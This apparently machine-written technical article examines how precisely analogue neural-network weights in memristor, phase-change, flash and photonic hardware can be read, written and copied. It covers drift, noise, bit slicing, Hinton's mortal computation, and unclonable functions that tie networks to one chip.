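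Wire resistance adds the same error each time a device is read, so averaging does not remove it. In *Linear, symmetric, self-selecting 14-bit molecular memristors*, Sharma, Rath and colleagues measured a wire resistance of 0.46 ohms between neighbouring devices along a row of their 64 × 64 grid and 0.39 ohms along a column. For the worst-placed device, this totals 54 ohms. A device set to 5.9 millisiemens has a resistance of 169 ohms, so without a correction it would appear 24% less conductive there.

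Sharma and colleagues calculated the wire resistance for each position and subtracted it. At 14 bits, one level at the top of the range corresponds to about 0.01 ohms, so the correction has to be very accurate. The resistance of gold wires changes by roughly 0.3% per degree, so warming them by less than a tenth of a degree would shift the reading of the worst-placed device by a whole level.

Reading a weight can also change it, because the reading voltage acts on the same atoms or ions that the writing voltage moves. In the model of *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses*, a reading at voltage v moves the state by sinh(v/V₀)/sinh(w/V₀) times as much as a write pulse of equal length at voltage w, where V₀ is a property of the device. The hyperbolic sine (sinh) grows almost exponentially, so small voltages move the state very little. With V₀ = 0.05 volts and w = 1 volt, reading at 0.2 volts moves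 the state about a ten-millionth as much as writing does. Reading at 0.4 volts doubles the signal but makes the disturbance 55 times larger.

The effect of reading also accumulates over time. A thousand seconds is a hundred million times as long as a 10-microsecond write pulse, so in this example the reading would move the device as far as 11 such pulses. The real devices were more stable. Rao's memristor stayed within its 2-microsiemens band through such a reading, and Sharma and colleagues saw no change in theirs from pulses below 0.83 volts.

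### Records since 2023

The molecular memristors of Sharma and colleagues have the most levels of these devices, at 16,520, or 14 bits. The team read the levels with 24-bit converters. The memristors contain a film of ruthenium-based molecules instead of a narrow channel in an oxide. Each pulse switches a small share of the molecules to a more conductive state, so the conductance rises in small, regular steps.

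In *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors*, Larsh, Biswas and colleagues (2026) used the earlier measurements to model these devices. They put the read noise at 27 nanosiemens at the bottom of the range and 80 at the top, with levels about 357 apart. Neighbouring levels are therefore 13σ apart at the bottom, where a misreading is extremely unlikely, but only 4.4σ apart at the top. There, if the noise follows a bell curve, a single reading would pick the wrong level about 3% of the time. Averaging a few readings would remove most of these errors, as long as the noise is independent from one reading to the next.

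Precision is somewhat lower in use. The journal version, *Linear symmetric self-selecting 14-bit kinetic molecular memristors* (2024), reports a signal-to-noise ratio of more than 73 decibels for calculations on the grid. That is a power ratio of 20 million, which corresponds to 12 bits under the capacity formula.

Xiao, Hellenbrand and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-Fast Non-Volatile Resistive Switching Devices with Over 512 Distinct and Stable Levels*, reached 9 bits with currents as low as nanoamperes. Small currents save energy, but they bring readings closer to the basic physical limits. At 1 nanoampere and 0.2 volts, with a bandwidth of 1 kilohertz, thermal and shot noise together total about 0.6 picoamperes. This limits the capacity to between 10 and 11 bits, compared with about 20 for the 1-millisiemens device.

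Most devices fall far short of these records. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) reports that most resistive memories in the literature have fewer than 100 levels, and that practical demonstrations achieve about 4 bits. Syed and colleagues give 3 to 4 bits as typical for computing with phase-change memory. Their own devices reached more than 5 bits, and more than 6 in some states. These devices reduce the noise using a design called projection, in which the reading current flows mostly through a stable layer beside the phase-change material.

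A single number can also be spread over several devices. *Programming memristor arrays with arbitrarily high precision for analog computing* represents each number as a weighted sum of the values of several devices, with later devices set to compensate for the programming errors of earlier ones. This corrects errors that stay fixed, but if the first device fluctuates after the second has been set, the fluctuation enters the sum uncorrected. The "arbitrarily high precision" therefore still depends on low-noise or averaged readings.

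### Is there a limit in principle?

Thermal noise sets a price on precision but no maximum. Reading a device for t seconds uses an energy E = GV²t, and substituting B = 1/(2t) into the noise formula gives

S/N = E/(2kT)

Each extra bit requires four times the signal-to-noise power ratio, so reading n bits takes about 2kT × 4ⁿ joules. For 16 bits this is 36 picojoules, so reading 70 billion weights would take 2.5 joules, excluding the converters and all other overhead. For 30 bits it is about 10 millijoules per weight. Reading the 1-millisiemens device to 30 bits would take four minutes at 0.2 volts. Its conductance would have to stay constant to about one part in a billion during that time, and no device described here is nearly that stable.

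Quantum physics sets no smallest step in conductance. In very thin metal contacts, conductance often changes in jumps of about 77.5 microsiemens, the conductance quantum, but a channel can let through only some of the electrons that reach it, which allows any value in between. Rao and colleagues reported levels 2 microsiemens apart, starting at 50 microsiemens, which is below one quantum.

The no-cloning theorem seems to pose a more serious objection. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek published it in 1982, as did Dennis Dieks independently. It states that no physical process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state to a second system while leaving the first system unchanged.

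To prove the no-cloning theorem, suppose that a machine copies |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. A quantum system can also be in a superposition, such as (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. Quantum mechanics is linear, meaning that a process acts on each part of a superposition separately, so the machine must turn this one into (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2. Two independent copies would be (|0⟩ + |1⟩)(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/2, which also contains the terms |0⟩|1⟩ and |1⟩|0⟩, so the machine has produced an entangled pair instead of copying the state.

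The machine could copy |0⟩ and |1⟩ themselves. The theorem allows copying when the possible states are perfectly distinguishable from one another, so it doesn't prevent the copying of ordinary digital files. Conductance is similar, because an enormous number of microscopic arrangements of atoms and electrons share the same conductance, and the copyist doesn't need to know which one the device is in. A 1-millisecond reading at 200 microamperes sends more than a trillion electrons through the device and can leave its conductance unchanged, so the reading can be repeated.

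The theorem does rule out a perfect duplicate of the device's complete quantum state. But the network's output depends on the conductances, and a second device can have the same conductance with all its atoms in different places. (Whether a brain relies on anything more delicate is a separate question.)

### Does a fluctuating weight have an exact value?

One could argue that a copy doesn't need to be more precise than the fluctuations in the original. On this view, if a conductance constantly fluctuates by 0.5 microsiemens, it has no exact value on any finer scale, so a copy that comes within 0.5 microsiemens misses nothing.

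Each calculation in the network uses the conductance at that moment, not the average. If the copy's average is off by only a tenth of the noise, no one could tell from a single reading which device is which.

A device's average conductance is a real property of the device, and it can be known much more precisely than any one reading. If two devices average 69.00 and 69.05 microsiemens, and each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 microsiemens, about 1,800 readings of each are enough to tell them apart with a margin of three standard errors.

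Differences this small can also matter to the network. Luquin and colleagues modelled columns of 512 devices whose currents add together. If every device in such a column is 0.05 microsiemens too high and all the inputs are equal, the total is 26 microsiemens too high. The noise in the total is only 11 microsiemens, because independent fluctuations partly cancel. An error hidden by the noise in each weight is therefore more than twice the noise in the total. If the errors had random signs, they would mostly cancel too, and the total would be off by about 1 microsiemens. A badly calibrated instrument is therefore a bigger problem for a copyist than random errors of the same size.

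The noise also has a structure. The four readings in the first section were 68.5, 69.5, 69.5 and 68.5, which is what a device with a single charge trap might produce. Another device could have the same average and standard deviation, but its readings could vary continuously and follow a bell curve. Dalgaty and colleagues propose hardware that uses such randomness deliberately, with each weight representing a probability distribution. A copy of such a network would have to reproduce each weight's whole distribution, and perhaps also how quickly its value changes.

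The argument is stronger for 1/f noise and irregular drift, because the average itself depends on when one measures and for how long. A copyist might measure 69.003 microsiemens over one minute and 69.007 over the next, and both figures would be correct. Better instruments would add digits to each figure without bringing the two closer together, and the extra digits would describe the conductance during that minute rather than a lasting property of the weight.

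## How precisely can a weight be written into another analogue device?

The reading of an analogue weight is an ordinary number, which computers can copy without further loss. The next error comes when an engineer turns that number back into a conductance. Outside the special cases noted below, the copy can at best match the original within a tolerance. A typical reading error of 0.5 microsiemens and an independent writing error of 2 microsiemens combine to √(0.5² + 2²) ≈ 2.06 microsiemens, so the larger error almost completely determines the total.

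### Pulse, check, repeat

Chips write a value to a device, read it back and correct it, a procedure called write-and-verify. They do this because nobody can calculate in advance the single pulse that will set a device correctly. Devices differ from one another, and Ulmann and colleagues point out that they respond to pulses nonlinearly and asymmetrically, so a downward pulse does not simply undo an upward one.

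*A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes an IBM chip that holds about 4.2 million weights. Each weight has two phase-change devices for positive values and two for negative ones. A strong, abrupt current pulse melts part of the material, which then cools into a disordered state that conducts poorly. Gentler heating lets it crystallise and conduct well, and mixtures of the two states give conductances in between.

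The first step is to scale the weight:

G = W × G_max / W_max

Here W_max is the largest weight in the core and G_max is the largest conductance that the devices can reliably reach. IBM measures conductance in counts of the chip's own converter and sets G_max at 80 counts when one device holds the weight. If the largest weight is 1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 40 counts. Writing it might go like this:

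1. The chip resets all four devices to almost zero, then sets one positive device to a high conductance.
2. It reads that device at 0.2 volts and gets 62 counts, which is 22 too many.
3. It sends a 125-nanosecond pulse, adjusting the current in proportion to the error. The next reading is 33.
4. A further pulse brings the reading to 43. This is less than 5 counts from the target, so the chip stops.

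The chip programs each device for at most 30 rounds, which take about 27 microseconds including the readings. It accepts any reading between 35 and 45 counts, so the stored weight may be anywhere between 0.44 and 0.56.

Using two devices per weight doubles G_max to 160 counts. The same weight then has a target of 80 counts, and the same 5-count margin allows only values from 0.47 to 0.53. When the target is too high for either device alone, the chip leaves one fully on and adjusts the other to supply the rest. Fully on and fully off are the least noisy states, so this works better than adjusting both.

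Resistive memory, the family that includes memristors, needs a similar procedure. In *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use one coarse pulse to bring most devices near the target and then fine-tune them. They make the next pulse stronger if the last one changed the conductance very little, and weaker if it changed the conductance a lot. They needed only eight levels between 0.5 and 35 microsiemens, about 5 microsiemens apart, and all 400 devices they tested reached the right level.

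### Programming noise

The check is a noisy reading, so a device can pass by luck. Suppose a device is at 47 counts, just above the accepted limit of 45, and the read noise is 2 counts. About 16% of readings will fall below 45, and any of these would end the procedure with the device still at 47.

To find out how well the 64-core chip stored its weights, Le Gallo and colleagues wrote random weights into every core and sent 2,048 random inputs through each. They then calculated the weights that best fit the outputs. The difference between these and the intended weights is mostly writing error, while the remaining output error comes from read noise, wires and converters. With one device per weight, writing error accounted for nearly all of the total error.

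Overall, the chip was about as precise as a digital one with 3-bit weights, or between 3 and 4 bits when it used two devices per weight. Rao and colleagues reached a much higher precision, 11 bits, with single devices in the laboratory. Rounding numbers between −1 and 1 to eight evenly spaced values (3 bits) causes a typical error of 0.08, and using sixteen values (4 bits) reduces it to 0.04.

Higher conductances have larger programming errors in absolute terms, but smaller ones relative to the value stored. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, explain this by a noise floor, which is error present at every conductance. Suppose the floor is 0.5 microsiemens and the rest of the error is 2% of the conductance. A device at 5 microsiemens then has an error of 0.6 microsiemens, or 12% of its value. At 80 microsiemens, the error is 2.1 microsiemens, or 2.6%.

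It therefore helps to place weights as high in the range as possible. If one weight in a grid is 4 and all the others are below 1, the others fall in the bottom quarter of the range. Büchel and colleagues cap large weights during training to prevent this. Someone copying a finished network cannot cap its weights without changing the network, but can scale the weights in each small grid of devices separately and have digital circuits undo the scaling afterwards.

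### Drift and temperature

A correctly written phase-change device does not stay correct. According to Le Gallo and colleagues, its conductance falls as

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^−ν

where t₀ is the time of the first measurement after writing and ν is the drift exponent. *State-Independent Low Resistance Drift SiSbTe Phase Change Memory* reports an exponent of about 0.04 at 65°C for a material developed to drift little. If the first measurement takes place one minute after writing, this device loses 25% of its conductance in a day and 31% in a week.

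IBM's chip corrects for drift by multiplying all the results from each core by the same factor. This would work well if every device drifted at the same rate, but the exponent varies from device to device, and often with the conductance too. If two devices have exponents of 0.03 and 0.05 and the correction assumes 0.04, then after a day one weight is about 8% too large and the other about 7% too small. The SiSbTe material has nearly the same exponent over its whole conductance range, which largely removes the variation with conductance.

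An engineer can also adjust the target value to offset an expected error. If a device will lose 25% of its conductance before it is used, writing 67 microsiemens will leave about 50. *Closing the accuracy gap between analog and digital AI*, an article by the IBM researchers behind a 2022 method of this kind, describes an algorithm that chooses the targets for a whole network by anticipating write errors and later drift. The article also describes a perfect replica of a network in analogue hardware as impossible. Adjusting the targets removes only the predictable part of the error, and the random part varies between devices and from one write to the next.

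Other memories have their own versions of drift. Li, Ren and colleagues note in the supplementary materials for *Robust distillation for compute-in-memory* that resistive memory relaxes after writing, sometimes very soon, and that the threshold voltage of flash cells shifts. Some analogue chips run flash cells at very low currents, where the current depends exponentially on the threshold, so small shifts can matter a great deal. For a typical cell at room temperature, a 1 millivolt drop in the threshold raises the current by about 2.6%, and a 10 millivolt drop by 29%.

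Temperature also changes the exponential. If a weight is the ratio of a cell's current to a reference cell's, and the difference between their thresholds stays fixed, warming the chip from 27°C to 57°C turns a weight of 0.5 into 0.53 and a weight of 0.25 into 0.28, but leaves a weight of 1 unchanged. Multiplying all the weights by one factor cannot correct this, because small weights grow by a larger percentage than big ones.

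### Wires and converters

A device may pass its check when the chip reads it alone but still contribute the wrong current when the whole grid is working, because the wires have resistance. Zuo and colleagues estimate this resistance at 1.73 ohms between neighbouring devices. In a line of 128 devices, all set to 35 microsiemens and with 0.2 volts applied at one end, the wire reduces the farthest device's current by 0.8% if only that device conducts. If all 128 conduct at once, their combined current causes a much larger voltage drop along the wire, and the last device receives only about 0.13 volts. This is a worst case, since real weights are rarely all at the maximum.

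One remedy is to check whole calculations instead of single devices. *A Fast and Accurate Programming Strategy for Analog In-Memory Computing* describes a resistive-memory chip that finds badly written weights by multiplying both from rows to columns and from columns to rows. An error that appears in one row and one column points to the device where they cross. Spare rows of weights cancel the constant offset of each output. The method made writing four times faster, and the typical error in the products was 0.64%. Individual weights may be less accurate, because each product sums over many devices whose errors partly cancel.

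In *IMC-CLINIC*, Chen, Chen and Verma (2026) consider rounding in the output converter to be the main remaining problem for the best current designs, which have largely overcome analogue noise. Their company, EnCharge AI, uses capacitors to add. Manufacturers can make capacitors very accurately because a capacitor's value depends mainly on its shape. The weights remain digital bits in ordinary memory, so the chip can hold a bitwise copy of them even though its answers are approximate.

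The converter loses precision because it must cover sums that almost never occur. If 1,024 products are each 1 or −1 at random, their sum can be anything from −1,024 to 1,024, but its standard deviation is only 32. A 9-bit converter divides the full range into 512 steps of 4, so one standard deviation covers just 8 steps. Chen and colleagues therefore clip the most extreme weights and inputs and magnify the rest to use more of the converter's range. This makes a few weights less accurate but brings the outputs closer to the correct ones.

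### Several devices for one number

Storing the same weight in many devices and averaging their values improves precision as slowly as averaging repeated readings does. Reducing a 5% error to 0.0125% would take 160,000 devices.

Wenhao Song, Joshua Yang and colleagues use a weighted sum of device outputs in *Programming memristor arrays with arbitrarily high precision for analog computing*, which needs much less hardware. Each device corrects the error left by those before it, and its output is multiplied by a smaller factor than theirs.

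Suppose the target is 0.73 and every device can miss by up to 5% of its largest value. The first device covers values up to 1, so the error it leaves is at most 0.05. The second only has to cover values up to 0.05, and the third values up to 0.0025. (Negative corrections need a second device in each pair, as before.)

| Device | Should add | Actually adds | Total so far | Largest error possible |
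|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −0.04 | −0.0415 | 0.7285 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 0.0014 | 0.7299 | 0.000125 |

Each step divides the largest possible error by 20, which adds 4.3 bits of precision. Three steps therefore give about 13 bits, although the individual devices are no more precise than before.

The method needs three times as many devices, or six times as many with pairs, and three rounds of writing. The rounds must run in sequence because the target for the second device depends on the result of writing the first. In USC Viterbi's *New Chip Design to Enable Arbitrarily High Precision with Analog Memories* (2024), Yang acknowledges the trade-off but considers the extra memristors acceptable because they are so small.

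Writing the third device usefully also requires knowing the total of the first two to within about 0.0001, so the reading must be as precise as the final weight. The scaling must also be accurate. If the second device's output counts for 1% more than intended, the total changes by 0.0004, four times the error left in the table. If the first device drifts by 1% after the others are set, the total changes by 0.0077, which cancels most of the gain from the second and third devices.

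Bit slicing avoids much of this by storing digits. Zuo and colleagues split each number into groups of three bits and store each group in a separate device with eight well-separated levels. The number 0.73 becomes 0.5656 in base 8, so four devices holding 5, 6, 5 and 6 represent 0.72998. A small error in a device doesn't matter as long as the circuit still reads the correct level, just as in flash memory. A copyist who read the digits from such a chip and wrote them to another would have a bitwise copy of the sliced weights.

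### Precise answers from imprecise devices

Zuo and colleagues at Peking University used these eight-level devices to solve equations with 24-bit precision. They reached that precision by splitting numbers into slices and repeatedly correcting the answer, and no single device stored a 24-bit value.

The task is to solve Ax = b for x, where A is a known table of numbers and b is a known list. One analogue circuit holds only the three most significant bits of each number in A and produces a rough answer almost at once. A second chip holds all the bits, split into slices, and multiplies the rough answer by A. The difference between the result and b is the remaining error, which the first circuit then uses to solve for a correction to x.

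The method also works for a single number. To solve 4x = 10, one should multiply 10 by 0.25. Suppose the rough circuit multiplies by 0.3 instead:

| Cycle | Correction | Answer so far | Remainder (10 − 4x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 2.52 | −0.08 |
| 4 | −0.024 | 2.496 | 0.016 |

The error shrinks fivefold in every cycle, even though the circuit itself never improves. But the 4 used to calculate the remainder must be correct. If the second chip stored 4.04 instead, the answers would settle at 2.475, however many cycles were run. Zuo and colleagues likewise found that the precision of the stored matrix limits the final answer. The rough circuit must also be accurate enough for the remainders to shrink. If it multiplied by more than 0.5, each remainder would be larger than the one before.

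In one experiment with a 4 × 4 matrix, the rough first answers had an average error of 18.6%, which is about 2.4 bits of precision. In another, the answer gained about 3 bits per cycle and reached 24 bits after nine cycles. The precision of the first answers depends partly on the matrix's condition number, which measures how strongly the equation magnifies errors. The circuit gave 2.4 bits with a condition number of 7.7 and 4 to 5 bits with a condition number of 1.6.

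The team calls its precision comparable to FP32, the standard 32-bit floating-point format. This is fair for the largest values. FP32 keeps 24 significant bits, and the team inverted a 16 × 16 matrix with errors of around one part in 10 million, which is about 23 bits. However, the solver uses fixed-point numbers, which are evenly spaced, so a value a thousand times smaller than the maximum has only about 14 significant bits, compared with 24 in FP32.

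The idea is older than this chip. *Mixed-Precision In-Memory Computing* (2017) describes solving systems of equations to arbitrarily high accuracy with imprecise phase-change memory doing most of the computation. Earlier systems calculated the remainder on a digital computer. Zuo and colleagues also did the multiplication for this step in analogue memory, though digital circuits still added up the slices and updated the answer. The widely reported thousandfold speed advantage is a best-case projection that assumes faster circuits and compares the solver with a single core of a graphics processor.

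A Chinese company, Anatrix, has since put the approach on a single chip, the AX100. Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip* (2026) reports that the chip solved a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds but gives no figure for its precision.

None of this lets a neural network correct its own badly written weights. A solution to Ax = b can be checked by multiplying it by A and comparing the result with b, but an ordinary network layer calculates y = Wx, and the only way to check y is to calculate it again with better weights. Repetition can even increase the error. *Transcending resistive memory noise constraints for high-precision analogue computing* points to generative models that build their output by solving a differential equation in many steps, where the errors from imperfect writing accumulate.

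### The price of another bit

Digital memory can store a weight with one more bit of precision by adding one cell. In analogue circuits, Büchel and colleagues say, the power and area required grow exponentially with precision.

For a single device, each extra bit of precision halves the range of values that the write procedure accepts. The noise in the check must also halve, which takes four times as many readings. If the final pulses land at random around the target, only half as many will fall in the narrower range, so the chip needs twice as many attempts. Together these make writing eight times slower for each extra bit, or about 4,000 times slower for four. Adaptive pulses like those of Zuo and colleagues save many of the attempts, but they do not make the readings less noisy.

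Converters have the same problem each time the network runs. Each extra bit doubles the number of steps a converter must tell apart, which takes four times the energy if thermal noise is the limit. Converters already take up most of the area in the design of Zuo and colleagues. Ulmann and colleagues describe an "ADC wall", where analogue-to-digital converters (ADCs) use more energy and space than the analogue calculation itself.

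With slicing, the effort grows much more slowly as precision increases. For 12-bit numbers, Zuo and colleagues used four slices of the matrix and fed in the 12 bits of the input one at a time, with positive and negative parts separate. Each precise multiplication therefore took 4 × 12 × 2 = 96 rough ones. The same scheme at 24 bits would need 8 × 24 × 2 = 384, four times as many, and twice as many devices. Getting those 12 extra bits from a single device would take about 17 million times the effort, because each extra bit quadruples the reading effort.

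## Can what a network has learned be tied to one piece of hardware?

Reading every weight perfectly and writing it perfectly into a second device may not produce a working network if the original network learned to rely on other properties of its hardware.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that what future computers learn might be tied to their own hardware. In the abstract of his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he points out that digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacturing so that the same program runs identically on every machine. A computer that learns could give up this uniformity and use very low-power analogue hardware, learning to exploit the peculiarities of its own components, provided that the learning algorithm works without a good model of them. The weights would then suit only that device. "When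 the hardware dies, so does the learned knowledge," Hinton writes, and he calls this mortal computation.

An ageing device could still pass on its knowledge if a newer one learned to mimic its outputs, but Hinton considers this slow and painful. Digital networks, by contrast, can survive the total destruction of their hardware as long as their connection strengths are stored somewhere, according to the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. Many identical copies can also train on different data and pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes, as Hinton explains in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023).

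### The same weights on a different device

A network computes a function f(w, d), where w is its weights and d is the properties of the device it runs on. Training adjusts w to make f(w, d) good at the task. On another device, with properties e, the same weights compute f(w, e), which the training never tested. In a digital computer, d makes almost no difference apart from rounding.

Suppose a unit has to calculate x₁ − x₂. Because of manufacturing variation, device A multiplies the first signal by 0.8 and the second by 1, while device B multiplies them by 1 and 0.8. These factors are called gains. Training on A gives weights of 1.25 and −1, which exactly compensate for its gains. For the inputs 4 and 5, the correct answer is −1:

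| Weights | Output on A | Output on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 (right for an ideal device) | −1.8 | 0 |
| 1.25, −1 (trained on A) | −1 | 1 |
| 1, −1.25 (trained on B) | −3.05 | −1 |
| 1.125, −1.125 (average of the two) | −2.025 | 0 |

Device B gets the sign wrong even with a perfect copy of device A's weights. Averaging the two sets of weights gives the wrong answer on both devices, so they cannot pool their learning the way digital copies can.

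B also does worse with A's weights than with weights meant for an ideal device, because training on A corrects for errors that B doesn't share. Suppose a device has a gain of 1 + ε, where ε is a random error of typical size s, and the task is to pass on a signal unchanged. A weight of 1 then gives an average squared error of s² across devices. Training on A changes the weight to about 1 − ε_A, which removes the error there. On B the error becomes about ε_B − ε_A, and because the two are independent, its average square is about 2s². With gains that vary by 10%, the typical error on other devices rises from 10% to about 14%.

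In *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks*, Bashir, Behera and colleagues (2026) derive the general version of this for chips that compute with light. If training can compensate for a share c of the squared error L that manufacturing causes, the error becomes (1 − c)L on the training chip and (1 + c)L on other chips. The derivation assumes small variations. In their simulations, the gap in error between the training chip and the others was 97% of the predicted size at one level of variation and 72% at four times that level.

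### Thompson's evolved circuit

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the best-known example of a design fitted to its hardware. Adrian Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other, and it had no clock with which to time them.

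A string of 1,800 bits specified the wiring of a 10 × 10 block of cells. Thompson started with 50 random strings, loaded each into the real chip and scored the chip's output. He then bred a new generation from the higher-scoring strings, with random changes, and repeated the process. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit performed perfectly as far as he could see on an oscilloscope.

The circuit did not work like ordinary digital logic. Some cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

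Thompson then loaded the final population of circuits into a different block of cells on the same chip. Every bit was the same, but the fittest circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new location. Evolution restored perfect performance after 100 more generations, about 2% of the number needed the first time. The circuit's performance also dropped on another chip of the same model.

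Even a bitwise copy of w therefore did not fully reproduce the circuit's behavior. But most of what had evolved still worked in the new location, and the rest was quickly relearned.

### From one chip to another

Neural networks can lose much more performance than Thompson's circuit did when they are moved to different hardware. In *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training* (2024), Xu, Luo and colleagues simulated a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its last layer is a mesh of interferometers, optical devices that split a beam of light and recombine it. The network was 92.3% accurate on the faulty mesh it was trained for, but with the same settings on other meshes, accuracy fell to 58.6% at the largest errors tested. Settings trained for an ideal mesh were 69.1% accurate on a faulty one, so training for the wrong faulty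 mesh was again worse than training for an ideal one, although the training methods also differed.

The properties in d include temperature. In a laboratory experiment, Xu and colleagues ran a digit-recognition network on a chip with tiny ring-shaped light filters, using settings trained on a simplified model of the chip. The network was 80% accurate at 22°C. When they varied the temperature by one degree in either direction, accuracy fell as low as 7%, so the same settings could fail even on the same chip.

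How much a transfer costs depends on how much the devices vary and on the task. Bashir and colleagues trained simulated chips to classify banknotes. Accuracy on the training chip was at least 99.9% at every level of variation. On 1,000 other chips, the same settings still averaged over 99.5% when the variation was low, but only 67.9% when it was highest. (Training on many simulated chips at once raised the latter figure to 93.7%.)

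A second task was to reproduce a given matrix, and the copies failed at a much lower level of variation. At a level below any in the banknote test, the copied settings had a relative error of 13% on other chips, compared with about one part in a million on the chip they came from. A classifier's outputs can shift considerably without changing its answers, so f(w, e) can be a good behavioural copy of f(w, d) but a poor functional one.

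Some analogue networks hardly depend on the device they were trained on. In *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a small digit-recognition network to 97.73% accuracy on a memristor chip. They report that weights trained with their method work on other chips without retraining, though they tested larger networks only in simulation. Their memristors are unusually uniform, the chip checks each conductance after writing it, and a digital unit keeps a precise record of every weight. What an analogue network learns is tied to one device only if training makes use of differences between devices, and this design probably left few differences to use.

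### Making weights useless elsewhere

Some engineers want to tie a network to one piece of hardware, because this could stop thieves from running stolen weights. They use physical unclonable functions, which are circuits whose responses depend on random manufacturing differences that nobody can control.

*Model-Inversion-Resistant Physical Unclonable Neural Network Using Vertical NAND Flash Memory* (Park, Koo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make one layer of the network itself unclonable. A weak erase pulse removes the charge from some flash cells and leaves it in others, depending on small differences within the chip. The resulting pattern serves as a layer of fixed random weights. The team trained the other layers to work with it using Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, in which each layer learns from its own activity, so no error signal has to travel backwards through the random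 layer.

The network classified heartbeats into five types with about 80% accuracy. When the team kept the trained weights but replaced the random layer with another chip's, accuracy fell to about 20%, the same as random guessing. These figures come from simulations based on measurements of real flash cells.

The effect of replacing the random layer depends heavily on its position. In tests with handwritten digits, the effect was large when the random layer was the first or second hidden layer and much smaller when it was the third, because the earlier layers had already done most of the processing needed to recognize the digits. When the random layer produced only zeros and ones, replacing it anywhere after the first hidden layer made almost no difference. A network can therefore be easy to copy in practice even if it contains a layer that nobody can manufacture twice.

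Park and colleagues did not test whether a thief could restore the accuracy by retraining the other layers on the second chip. The random layer may also be possible to copy. It must produce nearly the same weights each time the owner uses it, so someone who could measure its cells while they were active could write the values into an ordinary layer on another chip. The design guards against this by overwriting the pattern whenever the network is idle, which makes the cells harder to access but doesn't impose a physical limit on measuring them.

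Other designs only encrypt or scramble the weights. *Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (2023) describes one in which a device's randomness supplies the encryption key. In *Physical unclonable in-memory computing for simultaneous protecting private data* (2025), an unclonable function on the chip scrambles the stored weights. The learned weights in these designs do not depend on the device, so a thief who obtains them unscrambled can use them anywhere. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) also lists "fingerprint embedding", which builds device-specific information into the weights.

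It is unclear how well such schemes would work in practice. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) finds that the evidence for many of them comes from simulations or tests of single devices, and that few researchers have measured finished chips under changing temperature, ageing and repeated use. If a chip's response drifts too far, its owner can no longer use the network either.

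### Measuring the device

One reply to Hinton is that engineers can measure d as well as w. In the example with two devices, B needs the weights

w′ = w × (gain of A) / (gain of B)

which are 1 and −1.25. With these, B gives the same output as A for every input. The copyist has to preserve the product of weight and gain, and two test inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), reveal both products on each device. The result is a functional copy with different weights.

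*Hardware error correction for programmable photonics* (2021) applies this idea to optical networks. Engineers train a model once in software, then adjust the settings of each chip to cancel its measured errors. In simulations, networks corrected this way kept their accuracy even with errors of more than 6% in how the beam splitters divide the light. A typical error is 2%, according to *Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware* (Vadlamani, Englund and Hamerly, 2022).

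An exact correction is not always possible. Each interferometer has a setting θ, between 0 and π, that controls how it divides light between its two outputs. If its two beam splitters have error angles α and β, it can reproduce an ideal interferometer only when

2|α + β| ≤ θ ≤ π − 2|α − β|

A device with errors of 0.03 and 0.01 radians can reproduce settings of θ from 0.08 to 3.10. If the original network needs θ = 0.05, no choice of w′ will copy it exactly on this device.

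Vadlamani and colleagues avoid this problem by training on a simulated chip with the largest errors the factory might produce. Any chip with smaller errors can do everything the simulated one can, so the trained function transfers to it exactly. Each chip still needs its own settings, which engineers can calculate from its measured errors or find by automatic tuning.

These methods depend on a good model of device errors. An interferometer has two error angles and a known formula, but Hinton has in mind hardware with no such model, so nobody could calculate w′ for it.

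### Repair by retraining

Retraining on the new device doesn't require a model of its faults, and the copied weights are a good starting point.

*Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) describes a network that was trained in software and then transferred to BrainScaleS, a silicon wafer of analogue neurons that communicate by electrical pulses. Variations in the hardware distorted the network's behaviour. The team then ran the network on the wafer, measured how often the neurons fired, and used an ordinary computer to calculate corrections to the weights. The corrections worked even though the computer used a much simpler model of a neuron. Continued training of this kind can restore the lost performance, according to *The Operating System of the Neuromorphic BrainScaleS-1 System* (2020). *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) reports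 that the network reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits.

Other analogue hardware can use the same procedure. *Photonic online learning* describes it for optical chips, and notes that it takes longer when the weights change slowly, as heat-controlled weights do. In *A Fully-Integrated Memristor Chip for Edge Learning*, researchers trained the controller of a light-chasing car in software, moved two of its layers to memristors and improved them there with new examples.

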